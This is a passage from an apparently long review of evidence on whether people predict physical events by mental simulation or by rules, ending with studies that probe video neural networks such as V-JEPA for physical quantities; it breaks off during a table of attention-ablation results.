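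Sanborn and colleagues then extended the model to judgments of cause. In the 1940s and later, the psychologist Albert Michotte had studied when people see one object as making another move. He found that the impression was strong when the struck object left more slowly than the first one had arrived, and weak when it left faster. He thought this paradoxical, because the effect on the struck object is greater when it leaves faster. With a single set of parameters, the model fit judgments of both mass and cause well.

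Their result is strong evidence that people's physics is roughly correct and their perception noisy, but not that they simulate a scene step by step. The collision equations give the speeds after impact directly from the speeds before it, so a person who had absorbed those equations as a rule could give the same answers.

### Pouring water and honey

Liquids are a harder case for the simulator account because simulating a splash accurately takes an enormous amount of computation. In *Modeling human intuitions about liquid flow with particle-based simulation*, Bates, Yildirim and colleagues (2019) showed people a still picture of a liquid above a set of obstacles. In one experiment, people estimated what percentage of the liquid would end up to the right of a divider, and in the other, they estimated how much would land in a cup. The liquid behaved like either water or honey, and people saw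 it move only during practice.

The researchers compared five models. The main model represents the liquid as particles, each with a position, velocity, density, pressure and mass. At every step it computes density and pressure from the neighbouring particles, uses them to update each particle's acceleration, and then moves the particle. Changing the rules for how particles interact lets it simulate honey instead of water. The second model treats the liquid as a heap of marbles, and the third uses a simpler kind of motion. The fourth is a heuristic in which particles move down unless something blocks them. The fifth is a neural network that treats the problem as pattern recognition.

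The two models with more realistic particle physics gave the best single account of people's answers across both experiments and both liquids. Simulations with about a hundred particles, or even fewer, matched those answers best, whereas a video game might use 1,000 to 10,000. This partly answers the objection about computation, but the main model also needed time steps of 0.0002 seconds, or 5,000 steps for each second of flow. Bates and colleagues note that other programmers have kept similar simulations stable with steps of 0.01 seconds, which would need only 100 steps per second. They don't claim that people use this algorithm, and they expect that people have other ways of reasoning about liquids.

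### Using a learned mass in a new task

If people have a representation of an object's mass, they should be able to learn it in one situation and use it in another. Neupärtl, Tatai and Rothkopf (2020), in *Intuitive physical reasoning about objects’ masses transfers to a visuomotor decision task*, tested this with a computer version of curling. Twenty students slid pucks towards a target by holding down a button, and the researchers analysed the data of 16. A constant force F applied for time T gives a puck of mass m the speed FT/m, and friction stops a puck of speed v after a distance v²/(2μg), where μ is the friction coefficient and g is gravity. To slide the puck a distance d, a player must therefore press for

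T = (m/F)√(2μgd)

A target four times as far away needs a press only twice as long, and a puck that is 25% heavier needs a press 25% longer.

The students first took 50 shots without seeing where the puck went. Then they took 200 shots with two pucks of different masses and could watch the results. Nobody told them that the masses differed. Next, they took 100 blind shots with a third puck that was either heavier or lighter than both. Finally, they watched a film of this puck colliding 24 times with the two familiar ones, and took another 100 blind shots with it.

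After the film, the students adjusted their presses in line with the masses they could have inferred from the collisions. They had received no feedback on the third puck, so they couldn't have learned its mass from practice. The film showed pucks colliding without friction, so it didn't directly show how far the third one would slide. Across the experiment, their presses fitted the square-root formula better than a linear heuristic, once the model allowed for variability in their timing and a penalty that grew with the square of the error.

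It is hard to see how a rule tied to the look of one task could do this, but two slightly more abstract rules could. A student might use one to judge from the film that the new puck is heavier, and another to press longer for heavier pucks. The experiment shows that people can carry a quantity such as mass from one task to another, but it does not show that they simulate the puck's slide before pressing.

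### Response times and stepping

The evidence so far has been about which answers people give, not how long they take. In *Analog Imagery in Mental Model Reasoning*, Schwartz and Black (1996) showed people a still picture of two touching gears of different sizes, with a mark on each, and asked whether the marks would meet if the gears turned inward. People can solve this problem in two ways.

One method is to imagine the gears turning. The other is to compare distances along the rims. Equal lengths of rim pass the point of contact, so the marks will meet if

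r₁θ₁ = r₂θ₂

where r is a gear's radius and θ is the angle, in radians, from its mark to the point of contact. For example, a mark 90° around a 2 cm gear will meet a mark 60° around a 3 cm gear, because each is about 3.14 cm from the contact point along the rim.

Comparing lengths takes about as much work for marks at 90° and 60° as for marks at 30° and 20°. Turning the gears in the mind at a steady speed takes three times as long for the larger angles, in addition to a fixed time for taking in the picture and pressing a key:

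T = a + bθ

Schwartz and Black found this straight-line relationship in their first experiment. In the second, they found that people could also solve the problem by comparing lengths, and could switch methods when told to. Davis and colleagues, who are not proponents of simulation, summarize the data as largely supporting the prediction that time increases with angle when people imagine the turning, but hardly changes when they compare lengths.

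Both methods give the right answer, so accuracy could not have separated them. A process that passes through the angles in between should take longer at 90° than at 30°, while a calculation that goes straight from the picture to the answer should not. Inferring each gear's motion from the one before could explain such a pattern for long chains of gears, but not here, because there are always two gears.

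People might take longer to judge whether two distant marks would meet because distant marks are harder to compare, rather than because they imagine the motion. Schwartz (1995), in *Reasoning about the referent of a picture versus reasoning about the picture*, tested this by making the two methods predict opposite results. He showed 32 students an open hinge and asked whether a mark on the upper board would meet a mark on the lower one if the hinge closed. When the marks didn't match, the mismatch was always 10% of the hinge's angle, so it was larger and easier to spot at wide angles. A student who compared lengths should therefore answer faster at wide angles, and a student who imagined the hinge closing should answer more slowly.

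The students' times and errors depended on how realistic the drawing was. Those who saw a hinge drawn in perspective, with a rope holding up the top board, seemed to imagine it closing, while those who saw a few plain lines tended to compare lengths and angles. Schwartz and Black found a similar effect of realism with gears. So when people use heuristics in an experiment with schematic diagrams, the diagrams may be part of the reason.

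*Mechanical reasoning by mental simulation* (Hegarty, 2004) reviews this work and adds two reasons to trust it. Participants in the gear experiments did not know what pattern their response times should show, so they were probably not producing it to please the experimenter. People trained to imagine the gears turning also showed the same pattern as people with no training, which suggests that most people imagine this by default.

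In her own experiments with pulleys, people seem to have worked from part to part rather than running the whole system forward moment by moment, like a physics engine. When someone pulls the rope in a system of three pulleys, all of them move at once. If people simulated the whole system together, they should need about the same time to say how any one pulley turns. But participants took longest for the pulley furthest along the rope from the pull. They looked at the pulley in question and the parts before it in the causal chain, but not at the parts after it. Each step could be a small simulation or a single inference.

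Hegarty also describes experiments in which people simulate successfully but cannot give the answer in words. Two glasses, one wide and one narrow, are equally tall and filled to the same level. Which has to tilt further before it spills? If the water is a distance d below the rim and the glass has width w, it spills at an angle θ given by

tan θ = 2d/w

as long as the water still covers the bottom. With the water 2 cm below the rim, a glass 4 cm wide spills at 45° and a glass 8 cm wide at about 27°, so the narrow one must tilt further. Davis and colleagues report that 19 of 20 people who answered without visualizing the glasses got this wrong. But when people closed their eyes and tilted an empty or imaginary glass until the water would pour, they were almost always right.

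Two variations of the task suggest that people weren't relying only on angles their hands had learned from years of pouring drinks. People tilted the glass further when they imagined molasses instead of water, and said they were allowing for how slowly it moves. They also failed when they did the task lying down with the glass held sideways, even though they were told to imagine it upright, so their method seems to have taken the direction of gravity into account.

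### What brain recordings can and cannot locate

In *Functional neuroanatomy of intuitive physical inference*, Fischer, Mikhael and colleagues (2016) looked for brain regions that respond specifically to physical prediction. They scanned 12 people who watched videos of unstable towers and judged either where the blocks would land or whether more of them were blue or yellow. Both tasks used the same videos and were equally difficult. Eleven regions responded at least twice as strongly to the physical task.

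The physical task also demanded more prediction and more attention to positions, so the researchers ran a second experiment to control for both. The same people watched two dots that either bounced like billiard balls or moved like creatures chasing and avoiding each other. One dot then disappeared for two seconds, and people had to predict its path. Five of the 11 regions responded more to the bouncing dots. These regions lie in parts of the frontal and parietal lobes that other studies have linked to planning movements and using tools.

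Activity in these regions rose while people watched the dots bounce, but did not rise appreciably further while they had to imagine the hidden one. This does not fit easily with the view that the regions run simulations. Fischer and colleagues suggest that the brain may simulate automatically while people watch. Data from 65 people who had simply watched short film clips support part of this, because the same areas responded more to clips with more physical content. But the regions could also be registering what is happening without predicting what will happen next.

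These regions don't deal only with physics. About 45% of the locations in them also responded when participants had to hold more information in memory, in both a spatial and a verbal task. Fischer and colleagues compare the regions to a computer's graphics processor, which can run a physics engine but also does other work with similar demands. That comparison seems reasonable, but activity in these regions doesn't show that people are simulating, because applying general rules about objects would presumably activate them too.

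More recent studies examined what information these regions contain. Schwettmann, Tenenbaum and Kanwisher (2019), in *Invariant representations of mass in the human brain*, showed people videos of objects whose behaviour revealed their mass, and could decode the mass from activity in these regions. The code carried over between different scenarios, materials and amounts of friction. Pramod, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Invariant representation of physical stability in the human brain*, report a similarly general signal for whether a scene is stable. These results count against the idea that people rely on a collection of narrow visual cues, because a cue such as how fast something slides would change with the friction. They are compatible with both simulation and more general rules, since a simulator and the rule that heavier objects are harder to move both need mass as an input, and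 either a simulation or a rule could produce a judgement of stability.

Evidence about events that people infer but do not see bears more directly on simulation. According to *Inferring occluded projectile motion changes connectivity within a visuo-fronto-parietal network*, other researchers have found that activity in early visual areas during inferred physical events resembles activity during seen ones. People may therefore picture the hidden motion, either to work out the answer or only after reaching it by other means.

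### A shared ability

If people use one general mechanism for many physical problems, those who are good at one problem should tend to be good at the others. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* tested this by giving 71 people five tasks. Participants judged which way a tower would fall, followed a hidden disc as it bounced around an arena, decided which of two colliding bowling balls was heavier, estimated the weight of a canister from watching someone lift it, and predicted whether a ball rolling down a ramp would knock an object off a platform.

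Performance on every pair of tasks was positively correlated, from about 0.22 to 0.54. Towers and discs correlated at 0.51, close to the 0.53 between two halves of the tower task (though each half had only half the trials, which lowers that figure). The bowling-ball task correlated least with the others. The researchers attribute this to the bias towards the moving ball, which varies from person to person and which they consider perceptual. A single factor explained the shared variation well, and it was distinct from spatial reasoning and working memory.

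That last finding is slightly at odds with Hegarty's review, which reports that performance on mechanical problems like the pulleys correlates highly with spatial ability and not significantly with verbal ability. Spatial ability could contribute to physical reasoning without accounting for all of it, and diagrams of pulleys may require more of it than films of bowling balls. *When it all falls down* also concludes that physical prediction involves more than spatial cognition or working memory. It describes a collection of processes that apply simplified physical laws, and says these might use simulation, rules or both.

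The correlations are evidence against people using separate cues for each situation, but a core set of general rules could produce them as well as a simulator could. Someone who knows that unsupported things fall, and that the heavier of two colliding objects changes speed less, has an advantage on several of the five tasks without imagining any motion.

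## Human errors that a simulator should not make, and mixed models

General rules can explain many of the results that researchers cite as evidence of simulation, so the most useful cases are those where the two accounts predict different behaviour. Davis and colleagues collected many such cases to support their claim that the simulator account is both too weak and too strong.

### An eel in a closed tank

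Suppose someone puts an eel in a fish tank, closes the lid, and asks whether the eel will still be in the tank an hour later. To answer by probabilistic simulation, a person would need to know how eels swim, imagine many different swims, and check that each one ended inside the tank. A person who didn't know how eels swim would also have to sample from possible ways of swimming. Davis and colleagues find this psychologically implausible, and they seem to be right, since the rule that things stay inside a closed container gives the answer immediately.

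Sampling also gives the wrong degree of confidence. Battaglia and colleagues estimated that people use about three to seven runs per judgment. If the eel had a 35% chance of escaping in each run, it would still stay inside in all seven runs about 5% of the time (0.65⁷ ≈ 0.05). So seven runs without an escape can't rule out a one-in-three chance of escape, yet people are certain that the eel is in the tank. A programmer could make the simulated tank's walls impassable, but then the certainty would come from that rule, not from the runs.

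People also reason about things that nobody has specified yet. Someone on the way to buy a dining table knows that they won't be able to carry it home on a bicycle, whichever table they choose. A defender of simulation could reply that a mental model may leave some details blank. Davis and colleagues think this reply gives up what made the account distinctive. Philip Johnson-Laird's theory of mental models, for example, allows a symbol for "not". If we also add "and", "exists" and a way to mark what each symbol applies to, the model becomes equivalent to first-order logic. The computational advantages of simulation, and nearly all the evidence for it, depend on fully specified scenes.

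People sometimes seem to simulate only after they have reasoned. In one experiment, people read that a carpenter turned a screw, and then that the boards had been connected too tightly or too loosely. They found it easier to turn their own hand in the direction that would fix the problem. The text didn't include the direction, so they must have worked it out from what they knew about screws and what the carpenter wanted.

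People may still simulate falling towers, but this evidence limits how many other problems simulation could cover. Davis and colleagues suspect that researchers have overestimated that number by studying convenient problems. Battaglia and colleagues mentioned stacks of dishes and branches that might break under a child, but they tested rectangular blocks. Other experiments use discs that attract or repel each other at a distance, which are easy to program but which almost nobody encounters in daily life.

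### Errors that perceptual noise does not explain

A noisy Newton model makes only the mistakes that follow from uncertain perception. Davis and colleagues accept that uncertain perception could explain why people misjudge the masses of colliding balls. They see no such explanation for most other documented errors, such as those about how wheels behave or whether another person can see themselves in a mirror. The program that Battaglia and colleagues used can simulate a gyroscope, whereas people can hardly believe what a gyroscope does even when they experience it directly.

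Practical experience does not always help. The psychologist Rebecca Lawson dived regularly and knew that her weight belt was adjusted to make her only just buoyant. Yet she once slipped off a boat wearing that belt and holding two more, and sank straight to the bottom of the harbour.

Making a task realistic does not always prevent such errors. Defenders of simulation often blame them on unrealistic tasks, and the experiments with gears and hinges give this explanation some support. But *Grounding Intuitive Physics in Perceptual Experience* describes an experiment in which people walked in a straight line with a ball and tried to drop it on a target on the floor. At a walking speed of 1.4 metres per second, a ball dropped from 1 metre travels about 60 centimetres forward before it lands, so they needed to let go before reaching the target. About half of them let go directly above it.

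### Rating two events as likelier than one

A short video shows a grey cannonball flying towards a pink ball, which is falling towards a patch of grass with a hole in it. The video stops before the two can meet. How likely is the pink ball to end up on the grass? How likely is it that the cannonball hits the pink ball and the pink ball then ends up on the grass?

The second outcome can't be more likely than the first, because it is one way the first can happen. A simulator gets this right automatically. If the pink ball lands on the grass in 70 of 100 runs, and the cannonball hits it in 65 of those, the answers are 70% and 65%. Someone who ran a few new simulations for each question might occasionally reverse the order by chance, but the averages over many people should not.

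*Broken physics* (Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues, 2020) found that 60 people consistently rated two events together as likelier than one of them alone. A second experiment with 180 people ruled out several alternative explanations. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had discovered this error, called the conjunction fallacy, decades earlier. Davis and colleagues report that the physical version appeared with videos and still pictures, with colliding balls and block towers, and with several wordings of the question. *A Generalization Test of Conjunction Errors in Physical Reasoning* found it in some new set-ups but not in others.

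Bass, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning*, offer a reply that keeps the simulator. They suggest that people simulate only the objects that seem relevant to the question. The question about both events mentions the cannonball, so everyone includes it. The question about the grass doesn't, so people sometimes leave it out and imagine the pink ball falling straight down. If p(S) is the probability that someone simulates the cannonball when the question doesn't mention it, then

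p(grass) = p(S) × [p(hit) p(grass | hit) + p(miss) p(grass | miss)] + (1 − p(S)) × p(grass | miss)

Suppose that the pink ball starts above the hole, the cannonball has a 90% chance of hitting it, and the pink ball has an 80% chance of reaching the grass after a hit but only 5% after a miss. The probability of a hit followed by a landing on the grass is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. A person who simulates both objects estimates a 72.5% chance that the ball reaches the grass, with or without a hit, which is slightly higher, as logic requires. A person who forgets the cannonball estimates 5%. If 13% of answers come from people who forget, the average estimate for reaching the grass falls to about 64%, so the two events together seem more likely than one of them.

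Bass and colleagues tested this on 60 new participants with 15 versions of the scene. Participants also rated the chance of a hit and the chance of reaching the grass with and without a hit, so the researchers had only p(S) left to fit. The best value was 0.87, and the model's predictions of the gap between the two ratings correlated with the actual gaps at 0.91. The model also predicted that the fallacy should disappear when the pink ball starts well over the grass, because the ball will probably land there anyway and forgetting the cannonball causes little error. Over all 15 scenes, people rated the two events together about 6 percentage points lower than the single event, as they should. In the scenes most like the original ones, they rated the two together 9 points higher.

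This answers the objection well, because an ordinary tendency to commit the fallacy would not explain why the error depends on where the pink ball starts. However, people also committed the fallacy at two starting positions where the model predicted little or none, and Bass and colleagues did not test the model on towers or the other scenes. They also leave open how people decide which objects are relevant. Davis and colleagues had raised the same difficulty about choosing a simplification, and partial simulation makes that choice more important. But partial simulation does not turn into logic as a model with blanks does, because every object the person includes still has a definite position and speed.

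Bass and colleagues suggest that partial simulation might explain some older errors too. People who expect an object dropped from an aeroplane to fall straight down may be simulating the fall but leaving out the forward speed. The same could be true of people who drop a ball too late while walking, although this is less convincing because they can feel themselves moving.

### Missing objects and reversed events

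A full simulator has to keep track of every object in a scene and move them all forward in time together. *Limits on Simulation Approaches in Intuitive Physics* (2021), by the same team as *Broken physics*, reports that people had trouble keeping track of ten objects and often didn't notice when one or two appeared or disappeared. They also often put important events in the wrong order when predicting what would happen in a scene.

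Partial simulation can explain the first result, since people could easily miss an object they never simulated. According to Li and colleagues, Balaban and Ullman found in 2024 that people can track only one moving object at a time in imagination. That limit would help explain the missing objects but would make it harder to see how anyone could simulate a falling tower of ten blocks. Perhaps people move one part at a time, as Hegarty's participants seemed to do with pulleys. Someone who did this would have no shared timeline for the whole scene and could easily lose track of the order of events. But such a simulator would be much more limited than the program that matched people's judgments about towers.

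### Knots that people cannot judge

Most people tie knots nearly every day. In *Tangled Physics*, Croom and Firestone (2024) showed people two simple knots at a time and asked which would hold better if someone pulled on the long ends. The four knots used (reef, granny, thief and grief) look much alike, but the reef is the strongest and the grief often comes apart on its own. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

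| What people saw | Participants | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 49 | 42.1% |
| Computer renderings | 50 | 44.8% |
| Videos that they could rotate | 84 | 49.6% |
| Photographs with diagrams | 96 | 36.9% |

In the first experiment, no one's choices put the four knots in the right order. But people weren't choosing at random, since with the diagrams they picked the same knot from a given pair about 82% of the time on average. In a fifth experiment, people matched each photograph to one of four diagrams and got 92.5% right, so they could see how the strands crossed. Noise in perception is therefore a poor explanation. It should push scores towards 50%, but three of the four scores were significantly lower.

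Rope is difficult to simulate even on a computer, which might explain why a mental simulator would make errors about knots. Croom and Firestone doubt that this fully explains the errors, because people judge draped cloth and poured liquids fairly accurately. They also doubt that knots are too unfamiliar, because people do well with gears and pulleys. They suggest that when simulation fails, people may fall back on a cue such as how tightly wound a knot looks. However, people favoured different knots in different experiments, and nobody has identified the cue. A simulator that left out some of the friction between strands might also be consistently wrong. The results most strongly challenge the claim that people have one accurate simulator for everyday objects in general.

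### The cut pendulum

A ball swings on a string, and someone cuts the string. At the lowest point of the swing, the ball is moving sideways at its fastest, so it flies off in a curve. At the highest point it is momentarily still, so it drops straight down. In general, its position at time t after the cut is

x = x₀ + vₓt
y = y₀ + vᵧt − ½gt²

where x₀ and y₀ give its position at the cut, vₓ and vᵧ its speed in each direction, and g is gravity. When Caramazza, McCloskey and Green asked people to draw the path in 1981, many of them got it badly wrong.

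Smith, Battaglia and Vul (2018), in *Different Physical Intuitions Exist Between Tasks, Not Domains*, used three tasks to test how the same people predicted a ball's path after its string was cut. In the catching task, a knife cut the string at a marked point, and people moved a bucket to where they thought the ball would land. In the releasing task, the bucket stayed still and people chose when to cut the string. In both tasks, people did not see the ball fall and learned only whether it had landed in the bucket. Finally, people drew the ball's path on four printed diagrams. The researchers analysed answers from 32 students, who each did 240 catching trials and 240 releasing trials.

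A noisy Newton model's predictions correlated with people's average answers at 0.988 for catching and 0.998 for releasing. But the correct answers alone correlated with people's at 0.969 and 0.989, so the errors are better evidence. People tended to put the bucket too close to the centre when catching, and often sent the ball too far when releasing. The model used the same physics for both tasks and reproduced both patterns, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.93, because the uncertainty enters at different points. In catching, people are unsure where the ball will land, while in releasing they also click slightly too early or too late.

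The students' drawings were very different from their catching and releasing. Newtonian physics best explained how 24 of the 32 students caught and released, but only 7 drew paths that were even roughly Newtonian, and only 2 drew all four correctly. A wrong theory of motion, such as one with impetus, better explained how the other eight caught and released, but none of them drew the paths that their theory implied.

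The errors do not seem to come from the lack of motion in the diagrams. In a second experiment, 67 students drew the path on a screen, and about half of them first watched the pendulum swing. Watching it changed some of the drawings but did not make people more likely to draw the correct curve. When the string was cut at the highest point, only 6% of those who had watched drew the correct vertical drop, compared with 24% of those who had not, apparently because those who had watched thought the ball was still moving sideways.

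The simulator account does not easily explain this result. A simulation that ends with the ball in the bucket has already traced the ball's whole path, so anyone who ran it should be able to draw that path. Perhaps people do run the simulation but report the path badly, for example by taking a few rough points from a correct curve and joining them with a nearly straight line. Smith and colleagues consider this possible but unlikely, because people make the same mistakes when they describe the motion in words, even if they haven't drawn it first.

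Smith and colleagues think it more likely that people use two mechanisms, a simulator for catching and releasing and verbal rules for drawing. Catching takes precision, since a small error means a miss. Nobody scores the drawing, so "down and to the right" may seem good enough, and a rule provides that with less effort. They suggest changing how much precision the drawing task seems to require, but they did not run this experiment. Better drawings would show that effort matters, though they could come either from a switch to the simulator or from a more careful readout. Asking each person for many drawings of the same path would be more informative, because averaging them should largely cancel random readout errors but not the error from a wrong rule.

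A third possibility is that people have learned to go straight from the ball's position and speed to where it lands, without imagining the path. Smith and colleagues' own model solves the equations of motion for the landing point without stepping through the fall. A person who did something similar could place the bucket well but have no path to draw. The releasing task makes a simple habit unlikely, because people had to work back from the landing point to the moment of release, but it does not require them to step through the fall.

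The experiments are strong evidence that people have accurate knowledge of falling objects that they don't use when they draw. Two mechanisms seem to explain this better than one, but the separation between them may not be fixed. Smith and colleagues cite a 2005 study in which people judged a pendulum's motion more accurately if they first imagined it swinging. Davis and colleagues think the main problem is that people don't reliably use Newtonian physics even for this one situation.

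### Balance beams and the cost of thinking

A balance beam tips towards the side with the greater total of weight times distance from the middle. With three equal weights at distance 2 on the left and two at distance 4 on the right, the totals are 6 and 8, so the beam tips right. Someone who only compares the number of weights will say left. To make that mistake by misperceiving the distance of 4, they would have to see it as less than 3. Marcus and Davis argued in 2013 that imperfect perception could not explain people's errors with balance beams. A balance beam is also an unusual kind of tower, which the procedure that built Battaglia and colleagues' towers could occasionally produce.

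Smith, Battaglia and Tenenbaum asked why people seem to use rules for beams and simulation for towers. The classic beam experiments used plain diagrams in which a simple rule is easy to apply, while the tower experiments used complicated piles. Smith and colleagues therefore made more realistic beams, including some where people had to judge an object's weight from its shape or material. Across five experiments, a mixture of rules and simulation could explain people's predictions, but neither could alone.

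In their model, a strategy is a series of mental steps that can include a fallback. Someone who has to multiply 7 by 8 might try to remember the answer and, if that fails, add 7 eight times. Someone looking at a beam could check for an obvious difference between the sides and simulate only if they don't find one.

A made-up example shows what the cost-benefit formula predicts. Suppose a correct answer is worth 10 points, simulation takes effort equal to 3 points and is right 85% of the time, and the rule "the heavier side goes down" takes effort equal to 1 point. Simulation is then worth 8.5 − 3 = 5.5 points per problem. If the heavier side goes down in 90% of the beams, the rule is worth 9 − 1 = 8 points, and people should use it. People should simulate if the rule holds for only half of the beams, because it is then worth 5 − 1 = 4 points. The two are equal when the rule is right 65% of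 the time.

Smith and colleagues found that participants changed their mixture of strategies when the researchers changed which beams people could expect. This is better evidence for a mixed model than a good fit to one set of answers, because the researchers varied the proposed cause of the change. The model also did well on more complicated beams.

### Solving it from the layout

People can also save effort by noticing that a problem has only one possible answer. This would explain why people in the bouncing-ball experiment by Smith, Dechter and colleagues sometimes knew the answer long before the simulation model reached it. If one target blocked the only path to the other, for example, a simulator would still have to follow the ball through each bounce until it hit a target, but someone who noticed the layout could answer without following the ball. Smith, Dechter and colleagues accepted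 that people might be reasoning qualitatively in such cases.

Sosa and colleagues combine mental simulation with abstract reasoning in a model of people's reaction times on a bouncing-ball task. Reaction times are useful because a shortcut can save time without changing the answer. Suppose two balls take equally long to reach a target, but one has a clear straight path and the other has to bounce off several walls. If people simulate every step at the same rate as the motion, they should answer equally fast in both cases. If they can replace the straight stretch with an imagined line, they should answer faster when the path is clear. They could also combine the two methods in one prediction by simulating the bounces and then extending the last stretch as a line.

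### Tilting a cup of marbles

Li and colleagues asked 42 students to judge the angles at which 54 upright cups of marbles would spill if tilted. On average, the students overestimated angles below about 65° by about 8° and underestimated larger ones by about 10°. The simulator matched their answers closely below 65° (a correlation of 0.89) but not above it. Above 65°, the weighted sum of features did better, with a correlation of 0.84, even though Li and colleagues had fitted it to the correct angles and not to people's answers.

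Their mixed model averages 30 noisy simulations up to a simulated tilt of 68.2°, where it switches to the weighted sum. Over all the cups, its typical error in predicting people's answers was 10.0°, compared with 12.1° for the weighted sum alone and 17.5° for simulation alone. The improvement over the weighted sum is fairly modest, given that the mixed model also has a simulator and a switching point to adjust. Li and colleagues fitted the parameters to all the data and say they do not claim to predict new conditions.

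There may be a simpler explanation for the change at 65°. People answered on a slider that ran from 0° to 135°, so its middle was at 67.5°. When people are unsure, they tend to pull their estimates towards the middle of a scale, which would make them overestimate small angles and underestimate large ones without any change of strategy. The two boundaries that Li and colleagues found, 65° and 68.2°, are both close to the middle of the slider.

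Researchers could separate these explanations by showing cups already tilted by 40°. For a cup that spills at 80°, people would need to imagine turning it only another 40°. If people switch to a rule because long simulations take too much effort, they should simulate this cup and stop underestimating the angle. If they are pulling their answers towards the middle of the slider, they should still underestimate it.

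### Fixing the switching rule in advance

Li and colleagues did not measure how long people took to simulate each cup. They assumed that people mentally turn a cup at a steady speed, so larger angles take longer to simulate. If their theory is right, response times should rise steadily with the angle up to the switching point, much as they did when people imagined turning gears, and then stop rising because the weighted sum takes about the same time for every cup. The times and the errors should change at the same angle. If the researchers fixed that angle using half of the cups, they could check both predictions on the other half.

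A switching rule must depend on something researchers can determine before they see anyone's answers. For the bouncing ball, they can work out from the table whether more than one answer is possible. For the beams, they can count how often a rule gives the right answer in the practice set.

Davis and colleagues propose that simulation works well when the task is to predict something, the information is complete, a reasonably good theory exists, and the range of sizes and times is moderate. These conditions correctly exclude the eel, but they do not distinguish catching the pendulum's ball from drawing its path, because both are predictions about the same simple motion from much the same information. A rule that covers the pendulum must also depend on the form of the answer and how precise people think it needs to be.

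## Probing video models for physical quantities

Researchers could only infer from bucket and drawing tasks that people know more about a falling ball than their drawings show. An artificial neural network is easier to examine because researchers can record every activation while it processes a video of a falling ball, change some of those activations and see the effect.

Much of this work concerns V-JEPA and VideoMAE, two families of networks that learn from unlabelled video by filling in hidden parts, without being taught any physics. VideoMAE learns to restore the missing pixels. Meta's V-JEPA has an encoder that turns a video into activations and a predictor that estimates the activations for the hidden parts.

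### How V-JEPA responds to impossible events

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, borrowed a test from research on infants, which measures whether they look longer at impossible events. They gave V-JEPA the beginning of a video, had the predictor estimate the activations for what came next, and measured the error:

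S = ‖p(f(past)) − f(future)‖

Here f is the encoder, p is the predictor, and S is what the researchers call "surprise". They compared pairs of nearly identical videos, one possible and one impossible. In one pair, a ball rolls behind a screen and comes out again in only one of the videos. They scored the network as correct if S was higher for the impossible video.

V-JEPA was correct on 98% of pairs in IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes. It was correct on 66% in the GRASP set and 62% in the InfLevel set. Guessing would get 50%. These are best-case figures, because the researchers chose the length of past video that gave the highest score for each property. VideoMAEv2 did only slightly better than untrained networks. A version of V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours of distinct video still scored above 70%, so training on a wide range of video was not essential.

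V-JEPA did well when an object vanished or changed shape, but it was close to chance when one solid object passed through another or when two objects collided. This is an odd weakness for a simulator, since much of what a physics engine does is compute what happens when objects touch. Garrido and colleagues suggest that the low frame rate may be the cause, or that such interactions are rare in the training videos.

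V-JEPA 2, a later version, also did worse on more realistic scenes. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) used detailed backgrounds and moving cameras, and hid objects for longer. V-JEPA 2 scored 57.5% on *IntPhys 2*, compared with 87.2% on the original IntPhys. People scored 96.4% on the new videos.

Even a perfect score would not show that V-JEPA simulates. The predictor fills in a whole hidden stretch of video at once, and the formula for S does not require it to compute each moment from the one before. Researchers have to look inside the network to learn more about whether it does.

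### What a probe can test

The simplest probe is linear. It estimates a quantity y, such as a ball's speed, as

y = w · h + b

where h is the list of activations in one layer, usually averaged over the whole video, and researchers fit the weights w and the constant b to some videos and test them on others. If the estimates are good, the quantity is linearly readable in that layer.

A more flexible probe may succeed where a linear one fails, which suggests that the information is present in a less direct form. But the more flexible the probe, the more of the quantity it may be computing itself rather than reading from the activations. Researchers can also compare the weights of two probes. The possible values of a layer's 1,024 activations form a space with 1,024 dimensions, and each set of weights w defines an axis in it. If probes for two tasks define the same axes, the network may be using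 one quantity for both.

To find out whether the network uses the quantity, researchers have to change it inside the network and check whether the output changes as it should.

### Looking for a physics engine

Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) extended the dispute about human physical reasoning to neural networks in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*. They listed five things one might expect inside a network that works like a physics engine, and looked for them in the encoders of V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2.

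| What a physics engine would imply | What the probes found |
|---|---|
| The network derives acceleration from velocity | Acceleration is readable at the same stage as velocity |
| It stores velocity as horizontal and vertical parts | Speed and direction of motion separate more clearly |
| It reuses motion variables in different tasks | Direction of motion and impossibility occupy almost unrelated axes |
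| It stores each variable in a few dimensions | Direction of motion takes up dozens |
| It keeps the motion of each object in a particular place | Patches all over the picture come to carry direction of motion |

The videos made for the motion variables show a single ball rolling in a straight line, seen from above, in eight directions and at a range of speeds and accelerations. The impossible events come from IntPhys.

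In V-JEPA 2, the accuracy of linear probes for impossible events stayed near 50% in the early layers, then jumped to about 85–95% roughly a third of the way through the encoder. Joseph and colleagues call this region the Physics Emergence Zone. The largest VideoMAE-v2 had a similar jump, but the smaller versions had no reliable jump. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers and fell towards the output.

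Direction of motion became readable at the same depth, although speed was readable from the earliest layers. The difference between a normal video and one with its frames shuffled also became readable at that depth. The number of objects and the type of action did not follow this pattern. The name "Physics Emergence Zone" may therefore be slightly too specific, since the encoder seems to start combining information across a longer stretch of time there, whether or not the task involves physics.

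Joseph and colleagues then compared the axes for motion with those for impossible events. The average angles between them were 69° to 83°, where 90° would mean that they had nothing in common. An angle of 69° might look like partial sharing, but it is about what chance would produce. If one set of axes spans k of a layer's d dimensions, it captures on average a fraction k/d of any randomly chosen axis. In the ninth of the 24 layers of the smallest V-JEPA 2, direction of motion spanned 136 of 1,024 dimensions, so the expected overlap is

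136/1,024 ≈ 13.3%

and the measured overlap was 12.9%. Speed made a larger angle with impossibility only because it took up fewer dimensions.

The two tasks did have something else in common. These networks use attention heads to pass information between patches of the video, and some heads in the emergence zone draw mainly on patches that are close together in space and time. Joseph and colleagues blocked this local attention and reran the probes, with image classification (ImageNet) as a control. R² is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for estimates no better than always guessing the average.

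| Attention blocked in the emergence zone | Direction of motion (R²) | Possible or impossible | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Within 7 patches | 0.93 | 62.2% | 33.5% |
| Within 3 time steps | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| Combined, 3 patches and 1 time step | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

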